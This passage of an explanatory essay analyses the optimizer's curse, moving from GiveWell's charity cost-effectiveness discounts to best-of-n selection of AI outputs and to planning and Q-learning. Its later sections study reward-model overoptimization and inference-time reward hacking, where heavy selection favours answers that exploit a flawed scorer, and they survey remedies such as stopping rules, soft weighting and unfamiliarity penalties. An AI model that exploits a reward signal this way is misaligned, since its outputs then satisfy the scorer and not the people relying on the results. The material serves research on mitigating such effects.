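Ranking by raw percentiles penalizes unreliable estimates, but not by enough when the estimates are high. Candidate B from the earlier example, which scored 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, has a posterior mean of 1.6 and a raw 20th percentile of 1.58. A candidate that scores 5 with an error standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of only 1.0 but a raw 20th percentile of 3.32, so Haber's rule would choose it over B.

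GiveWell wrote that if it removed its adjustments and corrected only the final figure, it would move that figure toward a prior for each type of program, because a fixed percentile might not match its analysts' beliefs. Dickens had found the same double counting in his own work. He first widened his error estimates because he expected them to be too optimistic, then narrowed them again when he realized that the prior already corrected for this.

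### Adjusting the inputs

GiveWell applies its discounts inside its models. The main study of deworming found that treated children earned about 10% more as adults. GiveWell keeps 13% of that effect, which leaves a gain of about 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and because it seems too large given the small effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell keeps 74% of the effect found in a review of many trials. It applies little or no discount to the evidence on seasonal malaria medicine, since the trials were well run and produced consistent results.

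Its analysts find it easier to judge one input than a final figure. For example, they have some idea how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes, but little idea how cost-effective a deworming program should be. Adjusting each input separately also lets outsiders see and dispute each adjustment. However, the product of the adjusted inputs is the expected total only if the remaining uncertainties are independent. The method also can't correct a model that leaves out something important, and neither can Haber's simulation.

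An input that nobody adjusts can distort the ranking, as happened in GiveWell's model of malaria nets. Nets work less well where mosquitoes resist the insecticide, so the model lowers their estimated effect based on laboratory tests in each country. Within many countries, results range from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. GiveWell had averaged each country's results, which lowered the estimated effect by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria. This made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria as in Chad, and GiveWell may have sent too little money to Chad as a result. Moving both figures halfway toward their average would have reduced the ratio from 2.1 to 1.4.

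The other case involved vaccines against rotavirus, a cause of deadly diarrhea. Dividing one set of regional death estimates by another implied that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's diarrhea deaths in Bihar, India, but 36% and 32% in two Nigerian states. However, an Indian trial had found that the vaccine cut severe stomach infections by 54%. GiveWell concluded that splitting data by age, region and disease makes it easy to select on error. The solution in both cases is the shrinkage that GiveWell was already applying to treatment effects.

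GiveWell says it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth. It keeps 13% of the estimated deworming effect, but the right figure could be higher or lower, and GiveWell may never observe the true effect. It also can't show that its method works better than Haber's, because that would require knowing the true values for a range of programs.

GiveWell agreed to report more uncertainty. It planned to give 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and run simple simulations for its top charities, while still ranking programs by best guess. In an illustrative model of malaria nets in Uganda, the best guess was 18 times the value of cash transfers, with a range of 7 to 27. The blogger titotal wrote in 2026 that GiveWell still multiplied the deworming effect by 0.13 and made no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse.

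titotal doubts that the adjustments are enough, because GiveWell assesses each program separately and then selects among them. If the adjusted figures are true posterior means, selection requires no further correction, for the reasons Dawid gave. But nobody can confirm that they are, and if the adjustments for uncertain programs are too small, those programs will tend to win.

### Does a precise prior hide ignorance?

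Christian Smith, who was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of his two and a half years there, thinks people claim too much for the whole approach. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that the Bayesian correction is a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a tidy method that requires something people don't have. The correction works well for an organization with a long record of forecasts and results, but most donors have no such record, so they invent a prior.

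Smith's main evidence is how easily invented probabilities change. Atheists asked for the chance that an all-powerful god exists might answer 10%, 1% or 0.001%. All three mean "unlikely", but using them in a formula would lead to very different decisions. Smith's own guess at the chance that scientists will emulate a whole brain in his lifetime moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before he settled on 1 in 1,000. He also argues that Karnofsky's intuitions aren't priors, because anyone who can draw a prior can calculate with it, yet Karnofsky held that explicit calculation is rarely reasonable.

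Smith recommends favoring options that look good under several models, testing models where results arrive quickly, and learning more about the subject. Malaria nets look good under several models, because randomized trials, national malaria trends and the known effects of insecticide all support them.

Readers challenged these arguments in a 2019 forum thread under the same title. One commenter replied that a donor who finds several priors reasonable still has a prior, which is some average of them. The commenter also pointed out that Smith's alternative has its own curse, since the option that looks good under the most models will owe its position partly to luck. And most of Smith's advice would help someone assessing options at random just as much, so it isn't a specific remedy for selection. Another participant answered that there are several reasonable ways to average the priors, so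 averaging only moves the problem to the choice of average, and suggested favoring options whose value depends less on that choice. Smith conceded that a skeptical prior is sensible, but doubted that explicit calculation with a poorly grounded prior leads to better choices than careful, informal judgment.

The commenter also argued that only the ranking of the options matters, and Dickens's table supports this. The value of AI safety varies by 32 orders of magnitude across the four priors, but the four causes keep the same ranking under all of them. The ranking is more sensitive to the size of the errors. Dickens originally used errors of 1 order of magnitude for animal campaigns and 4 for AI safety. With those errors and his preferred log-normal prior, animal campaigns are worth 7.2 and AI safety 4.1, which reverses their ranking. In this case, learning how large the errors are would be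 more useful than settling the shape of the prior.

### titotal's simulations

Simulations can show how much such assumptions matter because the true values are known. titotal extended the earlier charity model to errors with twice the standard deviation of the true effects. The top estimate among 30 charities was then about 350 lives per million dollars too high. Subtracting 350 from every estimate would make the top one about right, but about 95% of the estimates would be too low.

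Spreading the money over several top charities reduced the overestimate but usually saved fewer lives. It helped when one charity had far larger errors than the rest and nobody knew which one, because a small portfolio was likely to also include a better-measured charity.

Reducing the errors helped far more. Cutting their standard deviation from 200 lives to 50 raised the winner's true effect from 85 lives per million dollars to 181. This increase agrees with the √k rule for the normal model, since k rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and √k doubles. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on reducing the errors and still save as many lives with the rest.

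*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, June 2026) applied the idea to threats that might wipe out humanity. The model has 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million. Higher probabilities follow a power law, so threats above any given probability are ten times as common as threats above ten times that probability. Estimates have log-normal errors with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, based on how widely experts disagree. The top threat typically had an estimated probability of about 1 in 100 and a true probability of about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

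The result depends heavily on these choices. With ten threats, the factor fell to about 1,000. Each additional order of magnitude in the error multiplied it by roughly 100. Even when evaluators underestimated every threat by a factor of 1,000 on average, their estimate for the top one was still about ten times too high. When half of the threats had errors of one order of magnitude and half had errors of two, the top threat in the less certain group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other group, but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

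titotal lists several weaknesses. Nobody can check the model against real extinctions, the power law is a guess, and the simulation leaves out errors that several estimates share, which would probably reduce the effect. The power law also decides much of the answer in advance. Under it, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so a list of 100 would contain such a threat about once in a thousand tries. Someone who thinks that serious threats are more common would apply a much smaller discount.

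A median factor also overstates the discount for someone who cares about expected harm. Under titotal's assumptions, a threat estimated at 1% has a median true probability of about 1 in 3 million, which is 29,000 times lower. Its expected probability is about 1 in 85,000, or 850 times lower, because a few of the threats with that estimate are as dangerous as they look. The discount for expected harm is still large, but it is about 34 times smaller than the median discount.

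### What carries over to AI-generated candidates

A programmer choosing among date functions can measure what GiveWell has to guess. Running a function on a few hundred dates with known answers gives a good measurement of its true quality, and the programmer can do this for many functions. If quality and error are normal, a line fitted to n randomly chosen programs estimates the shrinkage factor k with a standard error of

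√(k(1 − k)/n).

With 100 labeled programs and a true k of 0.2, this is 0.04, so the programmer would usually get an estimate between 0.16 and 0.24, compared with 0.07 to 0.30 without labels. GiveWell's 13% for deworming has no comparable check. A programmer with labels should therefore replace intuitive adjustments with measured ones, though a random sample of 100 will give little information about very large errors.

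Scores for AI-generated candidates are also produced more consistently than charity estimates, which come from different analysts using different models. That inconsistency is partly why Karnofsky let the error grow with the estimate. One reward model scores all 100 date functions by the same procedure, so its past errors are a better guide to its next ones, as long as the programs are similar. Testing the top scorers can then show whether extreme scores deserve less trust than moderate ones, without assuming Karnofsky's curve. He noted that a very high estimate can make further investigation more worthwhile, and investigating a program may take only seconds.

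GiveWell's warning about double discounting also applies to scores for AI-generated answers. Some verifiers output the probability that an answer is correct, and developers can calibrate these probabilities on labeled answers. If 80% of the answers rated at 80% are correct, the rating is already a posterior mean, and shrinking it toward the average or ranking by a lower percentile would discount it again. The calibration has to hold for high ratings and for the kind of answers the user is selecting from.

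Adjusting inputs also makes sense when a score combines several judgments. A model might rate a research idea by multiplying its chance of success by the size of the gain. If the model's past estimates were accurate for the chance of success but too high for the gain, the user should discount only the gain. The Chad example suggests looking for inputs that differ implausibly between similar candidates, such as very different estimated chances of success for two nearly identical ideas. GiveWell's analysts make these comparisons by hand for a few programs. With 10,000 candidates, a user would have to automate the comparisons or make them only for the finalists.

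Quick checks measure only some kinds of quality. Tests can show that a function reads dates correctly today, but not whether other programmers will find it easy to maintain in five years. Research ideas are harder still to check, since an experiment may take months and the most valuable results may take years to recognize. Like GiveWell, a user choosing among such ideas has few gold labels and must base the prior partly on judgment. Karnofsky's advice to look for independent kinds of evidence is most useful in such cases.

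## Choosing how many candidates to draw and which to take

A user who knows each candidate's posterior mean can take the candidate with the highest one, and stop drawing when another candidate would improve the choice too little to justify drawing it. Most best-of-n systems instead fix n in advance and take the candidate with the top score. The top-scoring candidate also has the highest posterior mean if all candidates share one prior and one error distribution, and if expected quality never falls as the score rises. Normal and Laplace errors meet the second condition. The two choices can differ if the reward model is more reliable on some candidates than on others, or if its errors have a heavy tail.

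### When to stop drawing

One more candidate helps only if it beats the best one so far, so its expected gain is the average of

max(0, posterior mean of the new candidate − highest posterior mean so far).

In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat each answer from a language model as a box. If the distribution of prizes is known, the user finds the threshold at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost, and stops at the first prize above it.

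In the example where quality and error both have variance 1, suppose each program drawn subtracts 0.01 units of quality from the net result. The programmer then stops at the first program whose posterior mean is at least 1.28, which corresponds to a score of 2.55. This takes 28 programs on average and nets 1.28 units, compared with 1.14 from the best pool of fixed size, about 30 programs. A programmer who treats raw scores as true quality waits for a score of 2.92, draws 52 programs on average and nets 1.20.

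If one error in a hundred is wild, the rule also needs an upper limit. The programmer should stop at the first program that scores between about 2.5 and 5.2, and keep drawing even after a score of 6. This nets about 1.24, compared with 1.02 for drawing 16 programs and taking the one with the top score.

Published stopping rules usually treat a candidate's score as its true value. *BEACON* estimates the mean and variance of the scores as it samples, and stops when the expected rise in the top score is too small to justify another draw. It therefore stops sooner when the best score is far above the average. This is sensible when scoring errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, a score of 8 would end the search at once, even though a program with that score is worth only 0.08.

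Kalayci and colleagues also point out that if prizes can follow any distribution, no stopping rule is always within a fixed distance of the best one. A user who doesn't know the tail has to assume something about it to decide when to stop.

### How quality changes as the pool grows

Researchers call it *overoptimization* when selecting harder on a score lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work builds on their measurements. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they selected answers with the small models and scored the selected answers with the large one.

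They measured the strength of selection by how far the distribution of winners moves from the generator's ordinary output. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the winner's average true quality, compared with a random answer's, was close to

d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 successfully.

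Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines slowly because d grows slowly with n. If the peak is at 100 candidates, the predicted gain is 92% of its maximum with 1,000 candidates and 74% with 10,000. It reaches zero only at about 5 million.

The normal model predicts the α term, since the winner's expected quality under that model grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula for normal errors and note that under it, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so they conclude that the errors were not normally distributed or that something besides independent error was involved.

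Larger reward models and more training data both raised the quality of the selected candidates, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but quality peaked at nearly the same n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the useful amount of selection depends on the amount of training data. In their model, true qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons, of which a fraction p is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the gain from selection is at most about

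σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM))),

where K is the KL divergence. Since K is about ln n − 1, the useful number of candidates grows no faster than in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data also helps very slowly. With p = 1, doubling the maximum gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The formula describes the largest gain that a given amount of data can support, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve falls. Taking the top-scoring candidate can do worse than this limit.

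### Right and wrong answers

When answers are either correct or incorrect, Yano and colleagues explain both the rise and the fall in accuracy by whether the top-scoring correct answer outscores the top-scoring incorrect one, as described earlier. Drawing two candidates instead of one raises accuracy if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the result depends on whether the scores of correct or incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail.

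Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. There are then four patterns. Yano and colleagues measured these means and standard deviations on 2,878 problem-generator combinations, and the last column gives the shares their figures imply.

| Higher mean | Larger standard deviation | Accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
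|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% | 18% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls toward zero | 71% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% | 1% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls toward zero | 10% |

The 71% looks alarming, but the fall may begin only at an enormous n. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the *turnover*, the pool size at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

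n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n* is about 23. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 268,000, and few users would ever draw enough candidates to see the fall.

The turnover is a rough guide and not the exact peak. When half of all answers are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, the accuracy of best-of-n is:

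| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks at around 7 candidates and has fallen only slightly by 23.

A user who knows these four numbers doesn't need to limit the pool. If μ_c = 1 and μ_w = 0, the chance that an answer is correct is highest at a score of 2.04, where it is 70%, and falls on either side of that score. The posterior mean is this chance, so the best choice is the candidate whose score is closest to 2.04. With 100 candidates, this rule picks a correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 56% for taking the top score, and its accuracy never falls as the pool grows.

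Even when correct answers tend to score higher, an imperfect scorer makes large pools much less useful. If half of all answers are correct, the chance that 100 candidates include no correct answer is negligible. But if the scores of correct and incorrect answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for correct answers is 1 higher, the top-scoring answer is still wrong about 7% of the time with 100 candidates and nearly 2% with 10,000.

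### Stopping without labels

A user who is choosing an answer doesn't know which candidates are correct, so n* can't be computed directly. Yano and colleagues estimate it from the scores alone:

1. After each new candidate, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to all the scores so far.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
3. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, compute n* from the fitted values.
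4. Stop once there are at least 32 candidates and n* is no larger than the number drawn. Then take the top score.

They tested the rule on the same problems. The results for four reward models, with a planned pool of 8,192 candidates, were:

| Reward model | Accuracy on all problems, without and with stopping | Accuracy where large pools did harm, without and with stopping | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
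| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| RM-RB2 Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a lot of computation with almost no loss of accuracy, but it prevents only part of the harm. On the harmful cases, the four reward models had accuracies between 16% and 25% with just 32 candidates, so more than half of the loss remains for each of them. The rule also beat five versions of Kalayci and colleagues' method at the same average number of candidates when that number was large. At an average of 512, its accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 31.5% to 32.4% for theirs. At 32, there was no real difference.

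The rule's weak point is its assumption that the two components are the correct and incorrect answers. They might instead be long and short answers, and on a hard problem both might contain only incorrect answers. Yano and colleagues looked for the pattern necessary for reversed labels to cause a harmful stop, and found it in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to be at least 1 apart lowers this to 0.4%, and the rule can still act in 57% of all cases. They acknowledge that score distributions with other shapes need more study.

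The estimate of n* is also very imprecise in small pools. With 16 correct and 16 incorrect answers, each standard deviation has an error of about 18%, even if the user knows which answers are correct. A true value of 1.4 could easily be estimated as 1.2, which changes the estimated turnover from 23 to 268,000.

A user who trusts the fitted mixture could compute each candidate's chance of belonging to the correct component and take the candidate with the highest chance. Stopping and then taking the top score leaves some of the mixture's information unused.

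### Picking at random, but favoring high scores

Other methods keep the whole pool but don't always take the top-scoring candidate. They give each candidate a weight that rises with its score, then pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

**Exponential weighting.** Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give a candidate with score s the weight

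exp(s/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches a random pick. With a fixed λ and a very large pool, the selected candidates follow the distribution that maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the generator's usual output.

**Linear weighting.** Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the weight

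max(0, (s − c)/β),

where the user chooses β, and c is set so that the weights average 1. Candidates that score below c have no chance of winning. A larger β spreads the choice over more candidates.

**Best-of-Tails.** Hsu and colleagues move between these two shapes with the weight

[1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential in the score, and at α = 2 it is linear. The method sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀) for each prompt, where κ is a Hill estimate from the highest scores and κ₀ is a constant. A heavier estimated tail therefore moves the weighting closer to linear.

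With five candidates that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and with λ, β and κ₀ all equal to 0.1, the chances of being chosen are:

| Score | Best-of-n | Exponential | Linear | Best-of-Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 4.6% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 93% | 80% | 33% |

Here the linear rule uses c = 0.5, and Best-of-Tails uses α = 1.90, which comes from the Hill estimate of 0.92. The weights in Best-of-Tails are also nearly linear, but it looks much more cautious than the linear rule because it has no cutoff. The settings are not comparable across rules, so users have to tune each rule separately.

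None of these rules is a Bayesian discount. If the posterior means are known, picking at random can never beat taking the candidate with the highest mean. In the table, the candidate scoring 0.9 is always the most likely to be picked, even if the user has good reason to think that score is a mistake. A Bayesian would take the 0.6 every time if they thought the 0.9 was a mistake, and the 0.9 every time if they trusted it. A random rule hedges between the two, like the lottery that lowered the largest expected regret when the tail was unknown.

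### What linear weighting protects against

Huang and colleagues assume that the user knows the reward model's mean squared error ε² on the generator's typical answers but nothing else about the errors. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, an ε² of 0.0001 could mean that every score is off by 0.01, or that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score while all other scores are exact. In the second case, best-of-n with 10,000 candidates would draw at least one such answer 63% of the time.

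Their bound on the regret of best-of-n, compared with some better way of answering, has two parts. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

C/n + √(n × ε²).

The number C measures how rarely the generator produces the better answers. As the pool grows, the first part falls because good answers become more likely to appear, while the second part rises because best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely to be chosen. The regret does grow this way in some specially constructed cases.

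For linear weighting, the corresponding bound is √(C × ε²) if β is chosen well. It doesn't depend on n, because the rule limits how much more likely any answer can become. With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the best β is about 0.003, so no answer becomes more than roughly 300 times as likely. The worthless answer with the perfect score would then be chosen at most about 3% of the time, however large the pool.

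This worst-case guarantee suits a user who has measured the average size of the errors but not their tail. However, guarding against the worst case lowers quality when the errors are harmless, and choosing β well requires C, which users generally don't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with several generators and a reward model called OASST. As the pool grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while linear weighting's rose and then stayed roughly level. But best-of-n with a well-chosen n was often just as accurate.

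### When Best-of-Tails becomes cautious

Hsu and colleagues argue that exponential weighting works better when the scores have a light tail and linear weighting works better when they have a heavy one. "Heavy" here means that many candidates score close to the maximum.

A high density of top scores can mean that the reward model is easy to fool, or that the problem is easy and most answers are good. The estimate is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores. The five candidates above give α = 1.90 whether the answer that scored 0.9 is good or bad.

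Still, Best-of-Tails did well in tests. Hsu and colleagues tested it with three generators of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion, using pools of 1 to 1,024 candidates. The tasks were GSM8K, harder competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Best-of-n and exponential weighting often lost accuracy in the larger pools, and linear weighting stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than linear weighting and avoided the decline in larger pools. The pattern was similar when another reward model judged answers to general instructions.

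One reason may be that a mistaken diagnosis often does little harm, because choosing at random among the top-scoring answers loses little if most of them are good. The results also depend on κ₀, which Hsu and colleagues set to the median estimate across all prompts, so a user with a single prompt can't set it the same way.

### Tuning the rule with labels

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose the amount of selection from data. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both a score and a measure of true quality. It estimates Q(u), the average quality at score quantile u, and looks for the n at which one more candidate neither helps nor hurts:

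∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The same approach sets λ for exponential weighting, where the condition is that quality and score are uncorrelated among the winners. Exponential weighting is also safer with quantiles than with unbounded raw scores. With λ = 1, a candidate with a raw score of 20 is about 9 million times as likely to win as one with a score of 4, so a candidate whose score was inflated by one very large error would almost always win. Quantiles differ by at most 1, so the ratio is at most about 2.7.

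HedgeTune also works with *Best-of-Poisson*, a variant of best-of-n in which the number of candidates drawn is one plus a Poisson random variable. The user tunes only the average number of candidates, and can closely match the results of exponential weighting in a very large pool.

Expected quality can change direction more than once as selection gets stronger. For example, suppose answers have quality 0 in the bottom half of the scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then has an average quality of 0.93 with 6 candidates, less than 0.06 with 500, and nearly 1 with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve turns at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality, which gives the same four patterns as Yano and colleagues' analysis. The example shows that the theorem can't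 hold that generally, so a user should look at the whole curve before accepting the point that HedgeTune finds.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score misleading only for the top few percent. When the top 5% were affected, tuned exponential weighting gave about 10% higher average quality than best-of-n from around 50 candidates on. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model again set the standard for true quality. HedgeTune found settings near the peak wherever quality rose and then fell, but picking an answer at random was best where the score was misleading throughout.

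HedgeTune resembles the cap on n from the labeled audit, and like that cap it can't correct errors too rare to appear in its labels. It is closer to a Bayesian discount than the other rules are, because Q(u) is the posterior mean for a candidate at quantile u. But once a user has estimated Q, it is better to take the candidate with the highest Q(u). In the wild-error example, the best cap is about 50 candidates, which gives an expected quality of 1.33. Drawing 1,000 and taking the candidate with the highest posterior mean gives 1.88, while taking the one with the top score gives only 0.2.

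This advantage shrinks when Q is poorly estimated, because choosing the highest value of a noisy curve is itself subject to the optimizer's curse. A cap is less exposed because it has only one number to fit. With a few hundred labels, a cap or a smooth curve with few parameters is safer.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

All the rules so far treat two candidates with the same score alike. If one of them is much stranger than the answers the reward model learned from, its score probably has a larger error. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for this:

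adjusted score = score − λ × unfamiliarity.

The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is. It is the size of the error a second network makes when predicting the reward model's internal representation of that answer. The second network is trained only on ordinary answers from the generator, so its predictions tend to be worse on unusual ones.

They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama 3.2 3B and scored them with OASST. They trained the second network only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any pool size and the accuracy with 512 candidates.

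| Selection by | GSM8K, best and at 512 | MATH-500, best and at 512 | BigBench-Hard, best and at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. The result wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's strength, since accuracy at 512 candidates was 80% to 81% with anywhere from 60% to 80% of the weight on familiarity. In one example, the reward model ranked a long but wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th.

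On the other two benchmarks, selecting by familiarity alone beat both methods that used the score. The reward model judged candidates poorly there, so including its score made the selections worse. These results reflect the weakness of the reward model as much as the value of the penalty, and a stronger reward model might benefit less from the penalty.

The second network also has to be imperfect. Larger versions predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but lowered selection accuracy, because they predicted unusual answers well too. Predicting the features of a random network, a common way to detect novelty in other areas of AI, worked much less well, with a best accuracy of 74.9% at 512 candidates.

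The penalty uses the same information as a Bayesian discount with a separate error variance for each candidate, but it can push a candidate with an above-average score below the average. Candidate A from the earlier example scored 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and B scored 2 with one of 0.5. Their posterior means were 0.6 and 1.6, so the Bayesian discount put B first. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation does the same if λ is above two-thirds. But at λ = 2, A's adjusted score is −1, worse than an average candidate, and it keeps falling as λ rises. Shrinkage never takes a candidate with an above-average score below the average, because a very unreliable score is uninformative and leaves the estimate near the average.

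A larger penalty makes sense if unfamiliar answers are also worse on average, which a Bayesian would represent with a lower prior mean for those answers. This is plausible on GSM8K, where many unfamiliar answers did not follow the required format. Unfamiliar research ideas may be better on average, and the same penalty would then reject some of the best candidates.

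## Discounting inside search, planning and self-improvement loops

A system that searches or plans makes many selections, each dependent on the earlier ones. A software agent might choose a library, then a design, then a program, scoring its options at every stage. The same discounts apply to these scores, but their timing now matters too.

### Branches that look better because they are larger

Suppose an agent must choose between two libraries for reading dates. The users' files come in many formats, and the agent will learn the format only after choosing a library. For every format, it has drafted nine programs with library A and three with library B. Every program has a true quality of 0, and the scores have independent standard normal errors.

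The agent values a library by taking the highest score for each format and averaging across formats. The best of nine scores averages 1.49 and the best of three averages 0.85, so A looks better only because the agent wrote more programs for it. Many search methods then put more effort into the branch that looks better, which widens the gap. With 100 programs per format, A's estimated value would average 2.51.

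Multiplying both final values by the same shrinkage factor leaves A ahead, so the agent has to shrink the individual scores before it takes the maximum. Here all the variation in the scores is error, so the shrinkage factor k is 0, every program's estimated value is 0 and the libraries tie. If B's programs were really better by 0.5, the unshrunk scores would still value B at 1.35, below A's 1.49. Shrinking each score toward its own library's average would value A at about 0 and B at about 0.5.

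A larger branch can be worth more when its candidates differ in quality. If quality and error both have variance 1, the best of nine scores averages 2.10 and the best of three averages 1.20. The candidates with those scores have expected qualities of 1.05 and 0.60, so A's real advantage is 0.45, half the gap between the raw scores.

The order matters in this example because the agent averages over formats after taking each maximum. If it knew the format, it would only have to compare 12 scores. Shrinking them before or after the comparison would then select the same program, as long as expected quality always rises with the score.

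Overestimates also add up along a plan. If the planner takes the best of three equally good options at each of ten steps, with new errors at each step, it overestimates the total by about 8.5. With correct posterior means, the planner can alternate between maximizing and averaging to any depth without this bias. The highest posterior mean at each decision is the expected quality of the option the planner would take, and averaging these values over chance events introduces no error.

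### Multilevel decision trees

Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, study this problem with an example about schools. Each district will use whichever of two methods of teaching mathematics works better there, and planners want to predict the national average test score. They have to take the higher of the two methods' average scores in each district and then average over districts. If the two methods are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 2 points, the higher one is on average about 1.1 points too high. Adding districts doesn't reduce this bias.

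The paper compares two remedies. The *parametric bootstrap* simulates new samples as if the estimates were true, and subtracts the average overestimate found in the simulations. *Hierarchical Bayes* shrinks each district's estimates toward averages learned from all the districts.

In simulations with 20 districts and three observations per method in each, the remedies removed similar amounts of bias. But the bootstrap increased the variance of the estimates enough to raise their overall error, whereas shrinkage reduced both bias and variance. Shrinkage did not always improve the choice of method, particularly when measurements were very imprecise. All the simulations used normal distributions.

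In *The optimizer's curse*, from July 2026, Gelman describes his earlier paper and Smith and Winkler's as two cases of one principle. Smith and Winkler's is about one choice among many options, while his is about many choices between two options.

The Bayesian remedy estimates what each district would gain from the method that is truly better, which can exceed what the planners will achieve. Suppose both methods have a posterior mean of 70 points in a district, with independent standard deviations of 5. The better method is worth 72.8 points on average, but planners who must choose now will get 70 on average. A search should use the higher figure only if it will learn which option is better before committing to one.

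### Choosing with one score and evaluating with another

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from the rewards that its actions bring. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves that estimate toward

reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) traces the overestimation to Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the overestimate then spreads to earlier situations as the method updates them.

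*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) uses a game in which moving right ends play and moving left leads to one of many other situations. Neither move earns a reward. After only a few games, Q-learning often moves left, much as the agent preferred the library with more programs.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One set chooses the next action and the other evaluates it:

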